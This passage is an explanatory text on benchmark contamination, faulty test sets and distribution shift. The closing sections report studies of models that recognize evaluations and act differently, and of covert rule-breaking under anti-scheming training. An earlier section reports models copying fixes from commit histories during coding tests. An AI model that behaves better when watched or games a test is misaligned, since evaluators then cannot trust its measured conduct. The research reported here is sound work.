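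### The rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests

By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original had come from, matching the original's mix of keywords. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, paid crowd workers to pick the ones that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

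Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

old test error − new test error = (old test error − old risk) + (old risk − new risk) + (new risk − new test error)

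"Old risk" and "new risk" are the risks under the distributions that produced the old and new test sets. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old test set through reuse (the adaptivity gap). The second measures the difference between the two distributions, and the last is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

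To separate the other two parts, they compared older models with newer ones. If researchers had been overfitting the old test set, the newest models should have overfitted it most and lost the most accuracy on new images. Instead, newer models tended to lose less. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in the data. They acknowledge that their argument would miss overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same number of points.

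They also showed that the scores depend on which images are chosen. For each candidate photograph, they recorded the share of crowd workers who had selected it for its class, and they built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. The set that matched the original test set's selection rates produced the average drop of 11.8 points. The set that required a rate of at least 70% produced a drop of 3.2 points, and the set of the most frequently selected images produced a gain of 2.1. All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied by about 14 points between them.

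Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the matching had been biased. With only about ten workers per photograph, some images get a high selection rate by luck. Choosing images by their measured rate therefore picks too many whose true rate is lower, so the new test set was harder than it seemed. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points in their estimate of the drop remained unexplained.

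The correction is further evidence that overuse was not the main cause. It also shows how hard it is to draw a second sample from the "same" distribution when the first depended on people's judgement in a loosely specified task. A drop in score on a rebuilt test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless other evidence rules out a change in difficulty.

### Random rewards and MATH-500

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem whose solution a program can check. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues assigned the rewards by coin toss instead. These rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so one would expect no improvement.

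Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, improved even when trained with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

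In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows how often each model did.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
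| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama, but Qwen managed only 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Skill at mathematics could help a model guess how a problem continues, but it is unlikely to explain why Qwen exactly completed more than half of the problems in an old benchmark and none in a new one. The contrast between two years of the AIME competition also suggests that skill is not the main explanation, though each year has only 30 problems.

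Wu and colleagues then built a test that Qwen could not have seen, using a program to generate arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 steps and, separately, on 700 with 10, keeping 300 of each for validation. Exact answers were too rare for a reward of 0 or 1 to work, so the "correct" reward rose as the answer got closer to the truth. Under this reward, performance improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

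Part of the gain on MATH-500 was due to prompt format rather than memorization. Developers usually wrap a question in a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking, but the original Qwen model had not been trained on one. Wu and colleagues found that the model scored much better without the template. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought it back to that score.

They conclude that contamination explains the gains and that strong mathematical ability does not. The evidence for the first claim is good for MATH-500, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Besides being new, the random arithmetic problems differ from competition mathematics because they require long exact calculations and are hard for the starting model. Random rewards might help a capable model on unseen problems of a more familiar kind.

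### Clipping, entropy and memory circuits

Shao and colleagues' original explanation involved clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its rise. Random updates might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues thought this strengthened a habit of reasoning in computer code, while Wu and colleagues thought it brought out memorized answers.

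Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both versions. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping lowered the model's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are, but accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and stalled in others where it fell.

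They argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A distilled version of Llama, trained to imitate a stronger model, also improved on MATH-500. In one run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker and possibly contaminated, showed no similar gain.

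Their mathematical model calculates how much credit correct answers lose when rewards are random. If c of the G answers to a problem are correct, the average loss is c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards disturb a strong model less. But a perfect checker would have given correct answers exactly this much credit, so random rewards cancel all of it on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not, by itself, why they improve.

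These experiments also do not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report that both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher model show contamination on MATH-500. The small Qwen model's failure does suggest that contamination alone is not enough.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards and tracked its perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. On MATH-500, perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the full text including the problem. In Llama and OLMo, it rose for both. Qwen was getting worse at modelling the problems while giving their answers higher probability, as one would expect if training had opened a shortcut to memorized solutions.

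To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. The transfer worked well up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21, so they concluded that retrieval starts in layers 18–20. They report that scaling the activity of particular units in those layers could raise or lower the gains on contaminated benchmarks. On LiveMathBench, training slightly improved performance on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this improvement mainly to better formatting.

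The intervention is stronger evidence than the perplexity curves because Yan and colleagues changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. However, one step in their study is circular, since they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which can happen for other reasons. They also chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because scores on it had changed so much, but in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed only one of the benchmark's 272 problems.

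Work from October 2026 allows for more than one cause. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 with random rewards and found that one version changed more than another even when both trained on identical answers and rewards. It attributes gains to what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. The model could be recalling a memorized solution or using a real skill that it seldom uses. *Checking the Checkers* also considers the question open, because the rival studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

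The dispute is about why the score rose, but for a claim of generalization, it matters more that Qwen could reproduce over half of the test from memory. A gain on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that Qwen will solve more new problems, whether the rewards are random or correct.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported faults in the tests and in the tasks' independence from training data.

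Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. The reviewed tasks were selected for their difficulty, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, but 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

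OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI does not report what share of the tasks each model had memorized, so nobody can correct the scores for memorization.

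The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. A model trained on the project's history can pass an unfair test that a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

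OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it, and later audited it as well. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249.

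This second audit concerns faulty tasks rather than contamination. Such tasks can lower scores if their tests are so strict that they reject good solutions, or raise scores if the tests check too little and accept incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests may account for some of those passes, but copying is another possibility. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. This copying happens during the test, so clean training data would not prevent it.

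### Evidence for a claim of generalization

A claim of in-distribution generalization should specify what counts as a new case, such as a new scan, a new patient or a new hospital. The test cases must be new in that sense and come from the training distribution, and all cases from the same person or document must be on the same side of the train-test split. Developers should report the number of independent test cases, how many models they tried on them, and whether they saw test scores before finalizing the model. If they did, they need a fresh sample for the final estimate. An accuracy of 93% on 10,000 independent new patients, measured once after all choices were final, would put the true error rate between 5.6% and 8.4% with 95% confidence.

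For a language model trained on web text, researchers can rarely describe the training distribution well enough to sample from it. They can make a narrower claim about new problems of a stated kind, using problems that were written after the training data ended, kept private, or generated at random. A lower score on newer problems does not prove contamination, because the new problems may be harder, as the ImageNet replication showed. Researchers can therefore compare the drop with that of models that show no sign of having memorized the old problems. They can also ask a model to complete truncated problems. Reciting the missing text shows that the model has seen a problem, though it may also have seen problems it can't recite.

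A claim that a training method improves generalization needs results from several model families, as well as the control run with random rewards. Researchers should measure the starting score in the prompt format that suits the untrained model best, so that they don't count a change of format as learning. They also need to check the tasks, including a random sample of those that models pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find tests that accepted wrong solutions.

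## Performance under distribution shift

A distribution shift occurs when the cases on which people use a model come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P. We can't predict from the shift alone how well a model will do. In the cow-and-camel problem, the same change of photographer lowered the background follower's accuracy by 45 points and left the hump follower's unchanged. Anyone making a claim about a model's performance therefore has to name Q, for example chest X-rays from a particular hospital in a particular year.

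### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of an input together with its label factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the label. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

- Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x). Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, who call it individual selection bias, describe a classifier of everyday objects that learns from photographs and then has to classify paintings. A painted chair is still a chair.
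- Label shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y). Pneumonia may become rarer in summer while looking the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift changes P(y | x). A user who welcomed a newsletter last year may want the same newsletter filtered out this year.

Label shift can make a model less useful without changing its accuracy. If camels fall from 50% of the photographs to 10%, the hump follower is still right 80% of the time, but only 31% of its "camel" answers are correct, down from 80%.

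Real shifts often change both P(x) and P(y | x). The new photographer raises the share of photographs in which hump and background disagree from 23% to 50%, which changes P(x). An animal with a visible hump on grass was a camel 17% of the time in training and is a camel 80% of the time in the new photographs, so P(y | x) changes too.

### Importance weighting

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk on Q from data drawn from P. They give each case a weight that says how much more common it is in Q:

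R_Q(f) = E[w(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P and w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y)

Multiplying every probability in P by its weight turns it into the corresponding probability in Q, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the new risk. Developers can also train on the weighted loss. The difficulty is finding the weights, which have two factors:

w(x, y) = [Q(x) / P(x)] · [Q(y | x) / P(y | x)]

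The first factor can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both distributions, but estimating the second requires labels from Q. Under covariate shift, the second factor equals 1 and can be ignored, but whether the shift is covariate cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

Suppose someone has the new photographer's pictures without labels and assumes covariate shift. Photographs in which hump and background agree get a weight of 0.50/0.77 = 0.65, and the others get 0.50/0.23 = 2.17. The background follower's weighted accuracy is then 90.7%, but its true accuracy on the new photographs is 50%.

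With labels from Q, the 50 of 1,000 training photographs that have misleading backgrounds would each get a weight of 10, and the other 950 would each get 0.53. These weights give the correct answer of 50%, but the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. By the standard formula (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted photographs are equivalent to about 190 unweighted ones. If Q contains inputs that have zero probability under P, such as cows in snow, no weighting of the old data can represent them.

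Label shift is easier to correct because the weights are Q(y)/P(y), and we can estimate Q(y) from the model's answers. The hump follower answers "camel" for 80% of camels and 20% of cows. If it answers "camel" for 26% of new photographs, then 10% of those photographs show camels, since 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26. This calculation assumes that camels and cows look the same as before.

### The Ben-David bound

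A theorem by Shai Ben-David, co-author of the textbook with the papayas, and his colleagues limits how bad the risk on Q can be. As *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) states it, every model h in a class H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ

The theorem uses the 0-1 loss. The distance d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between P and Q in how often two models in H disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of risks on P and Q that a single model in H can achieve.

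To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. That rate is at most ½ · d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement on P. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

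Developers can estimate R_P(h) from a labelled test set. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) explain in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* that unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the distance, provided that H is not too flexible. In effect, one trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart, and the better it does, the larger the distance. A more flexible class can give a much larger distance for the same data. But λ includes h*'s risk on Q, which nobody can estimate without target labels, so calling λ small means assuming that some model in the class does well on both distributions.

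The hump and background followers disagree on 23% of the old photographs and 50% of the new ones, so if H contains only these two models, half the distance is 0.50 − 0.23 = 0.27. The hump follower has the lower combined risk, so λ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. For the background follower, the bound on risk on the new photographs is 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72, and the true risk is 0.50. For the hump follower, the bound is 0.87 and the true risk is 0.20. The bound holds for both models, but it is lower for the background follower, which has the higher true risk.

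Some methods try to lower the bound by training a network to produce features that have the same distribution in P and Q. *Joint Contrastive Learning* warns that this isn't sufficient, and the toy problem shows why. Half the backgrounds are green in both sets of photographs, so a model that uses only the background has a distance of 0 and a training risk of 5%. Developers can measure these two terms, which add up to 0.05, but not the remaining term, which is 0.55. The model's accuracy on new photographs is 50%.

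### Pneumonia across hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) became a standard example of failure under shift. The researchers trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. They measured AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

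| Model and test cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai, new patients from both | 0.931 |
| Same network, new NIH patients only | 0.733 |
| Same network, new Mount Sinai patients only | 0.805 |
| Same network, Indiana patients | 0.815 |
| Ranking by hospital alone, patients from NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.861 |

The network ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as it did within either training hospital, although its AUC fell from 0.931 on the two hospitals' pooled patients to 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled AUC was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. If the test patients followed those rates, then in about 73% of the pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital, and a separate network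 recognized it in more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew new training groups in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, varied. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 at the training hospitals and 0.683 in Indiana. This is better evidence than the original comparison because only the hospital rates changed.

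Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The labels also differed slightly between sites. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so there may have been some concept shift as well.

Performance also depended on which other hospital the network was tested at. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 on new patients there and 0.717 at NIH, a clear drop. Its score in Indiana, 0.756, was not significantly lower than its score at Mount Sinai.

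### Underspecification

In the pneumonia study, relying on the hospital improved the ordinary test score. In other cases, models with equally good test scores behave differently after a shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

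One illustration is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate equal to the daily transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period in days. A transmission rate of 0.2 with a 10-day infectious period and a rate of 0.3 with a 5-day period both give growth of 0.1 per day, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But in the standard equations, the first epidemic eventually infects about 80% of the population and the second about 58%.

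D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly the same on the standard ImageNet test but varied much more on some kinds of distorted images. Medical imaging models also varied more on data from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

In a larger example, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with about 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs still left large variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

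### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, on several tasks and plotted each model's accuracy on Q against its accuracy on P. On most shifts, the points lay close to a line, though the tumour images were an exception. This pattern is far more regular than the Ben-David bound implies, since the bound only limits the risk.

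Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line relating models' accuracy on the original test data to their accuracy on shifted data. They first applied the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function to each accuracy, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, 98.4% between 162 models on satellite images from later years, and 88.1% between 66 pretrained models on wildlife photographs from new cameras. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

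The line need not be the diagonal on which both accuracies are equal. It gives each model an expected accuracy on Q, and researchers call any accuracy above that expectation effective robustness:

effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f))

The function β is the fitted line, converted back to ordinary accuracies. A line through AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested on the old and new ImageNet images is a rough stand-in for a fit to hundreds of models. It predicts 57.5% on the new images for a model that scores 70% on the old ones. If that model scores 62% on the new images, its effective robustness is 4.5 points, though it is still less accurate on them than the best model. Effective robustness measures whether a method raises accuracy on the new images beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, and it depends on which models define the line.

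On wildlife photographs, for example, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, but on satellite images the two groups shared a line. Some artificial distortions, such as random pixel noise, gave no clear line.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which the relationship reverses. They trained networks to tell digits below 5 from the rest, gave the digits colours correlated with the labels, and corrupted some labels. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly. When training had little label noise, networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on a shifted test set with clean labels and a weaker colour correlation. With more noise, they were less accurate on the shifted test set.

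Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal among more than 400 networks trained on satellite images when they made each image's region a misleading clue to its label and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Without label noise, the relationship was positive despite the misleading clue. It was also positive, though weaker, among networks that hadn't fitted all the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early. The reversal therefore seems to require both spurious features and memorized noise.

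Sanyal and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and choose a class by the sign of the total. Such a classifier can memorize wrong labels by putting small weights on many features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k irrelevant features, and a shift moves each of them by an average of 0.5 in the harmful direction, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The average total then falls by 0.05k. If no total exceeded 1 before the shift, then by the theorem each case on the positive side is misclassified with probability at least 34% when k is 30, and at least 99.97% when k is 100.

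The theorem also suggests why more data may not help. At a fixed noise rate, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations with noise, more data raised accuracy on P and lowered it on Q.

### One shifted test and the next

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether accuracy on one shifted test predicts accuracy on another. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on up to 128 examples from one dataset, either SNLI or MNLI, and measured accuracy on that dataset and seven others throughout training.

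A plain correlation between accuracy on two shifted tests would mostly reflect that a better model tends to do better on everything. Boglioni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations. For each shifted test, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the accuracy on the training dataset at the same point in training. They then subtracted the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy and correlated the remainders. For example, if the curves predict 75% and 60% on two tests and the model scores 79% and 57%, the remainders are +4 and −3 points. When the remainders tend to have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative.

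They found no stable pattern. The same pair of tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The accuracies also show how much the choice of test matters. These are results for the largest model of each family after training on SNLI, where chance is 50%:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
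| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, although someone who tested it only on MNLI could conclude that it had learned the task in a general form. The ranking of the two models also depends on the test.

This finding is compatible with the linear trends Miller and colleagues reported, because they compared models over a wide range of ordinary accuracy, whereas Boglioni and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy and studied the remaining variation. That variation includes chance fluctuations during training, and each correlation used only three runs. The study also covers a single task and fairly old models, and its checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive.

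Methods designed to improve performance under shift are similarly inconsistent. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best method on the Waterbirds benchmark was the second worst on NICO++. They argue that the benchmarks measure different things, since a spurious feature is the main difficulty in Waterbirds but not in NICO++.

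Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. They conclude that specialized methods improve only marginally on ordinary training. In sentiment analysis, the best method reached 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. The conclusion fits their motor-fault data less well, because the gap there was larger, with 78.2% for the best method and 69.9% for ordinary training. But the method that did best on kitchen videos with sound did worst on the motor-fault data, below ordinary training.

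### Leaving out whole datasets

When developers have data from several sources, they can imitate a shift by withholding one source at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or instructions hidden in a web page to hijack an AI agent. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. Its main classifier is a logistic regression trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it processes a prompt.

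Fomin evaluated this classifier in three ways:

| Evaluation | What the classifier has seen | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.996 |
| Held-out test sets | Other prompts from the same datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave one dataset out | Only prompts from other datasets | 0.912 |

Five-fold cross-validation divides all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The held-out sets are official test sets that came with six of the datasets. They are held out in the usual sense, but the classifier has trained on prompts from the same six sources. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes an entire dataset from training and tests on it, then repeats this for the next. (Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds.)

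An AUC of 0.996 means that the classifier misranks about 1 in 250 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt. At 0.912, it misranks about 1 in 11. The design matters because six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing the dataset reveals the label, much as recognizing the hospital did in the pneumonia study. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed gaps. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when training had excluded the dataset. With Llama and three other language models, AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing than in cross-validation.

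Fomin computed the 0.912 AUC by pooling the predictions from all rounds, because a dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own. Each round has a different classifier, and pooling can lower the AUC if one classifier gives higher scores overall than another, even when each ranks prompts well. The per-dataset accuracies do not have this problem. The 17 datasets are public collections rather than a random sample of what a deployed system will receive. Attackers may also choose prompts specifically to get past the classifier, which is a question of robustness.

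A dataset withheld from the classifier may still have been in the training data of the language model underneath. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, raise this concern about CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, which has probably seen many of the styles that tests treat as new. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, measured how far 33 other datasets were from ImageNet in both images and class names, and found lower accuracy on the more distant ones (a correlation of −0.76). When they measured distance using images alone, the correlation was only −0.10.

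They also trained CLIP to forget the styles in the DomainNet collection. Its average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by about as much, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so the procedure may have damaged the model in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much CLIP depended on having seen those styles.

### Goal misgeneralization

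Besides making a model less accurate, a distribution shift can lead a system that acts, such as a game-playing agent, to pursue the wrong goal while keeping its skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

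"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in training, so this is also a case of underspecification. Testing on new levels with the coin still at the end could not have distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

"Goal" here means an outcome that the agent's behaviour reliably brings about across many situations, whether or not the agent represents that outcome internally. An agent that fails to collect the coin gets the same reward whether it fell into a pit or ran expertly past the coin. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record the skill (getting through the level) separately from the intended result (getting the coin).

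### Tests that a model can recognize

Safety tests and ordinary use are also different distributions, and a language model may be able to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, below the human baseline of 0.92. The models date from early 2025, so these figures don't estimate how well current systems would do.

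If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, evaluations can misstate how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 1%, while the rate in real use will be 10%.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. On a varied set of tests unlike the training cases, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This improvement may have depended partly on the models recognizing that they were being tested, since their written reasoning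 often mentioned that possibility. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the new version described the situation as a test and more common if it did not.

The researchers concluded that awareness of being tested may explain part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. The intervention is evidence that this awareness has a causal effect, but it doesn't show how much of the fall would remain in ordinary use. A model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them in its written reasoning.

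### Evidence for a claim about a second distribution

The most direct evidence of performance on the named distribution Q comes from a labelled random sample of Q that developers have not used to choose the model. With 400 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 6.8 percentage points for accuracy at 95% confidence. If developers have no labels from Q, they should say which assumption replaces them, such as an unchanged P(y | x), and why it is plausible. Comparing unlabelled inputs can show that the data have changed, but not how much the change has reduced accuracy.

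A claim about new hospitals in general requires a sample of hospitals, no matter how many patients come from any one of them. If a model passes at ten randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 26% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. Leave-one-source-out tests are useful when nobody can collect such a sample, provided developers report results for each source separately and check whether pretraining already covered that source.

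Several training runs with different seeds can expose underspecification. A model trained on data from Q can help separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new cases. In Dong and colleagues' motor-fault tests, such a model scored 99.9%, while a model trained in the ordinary way on the other sources scored 69.9%, so the new cases weren't inherently hard. A claim of effective robustness also requires the baseline models and the line fitted to them.

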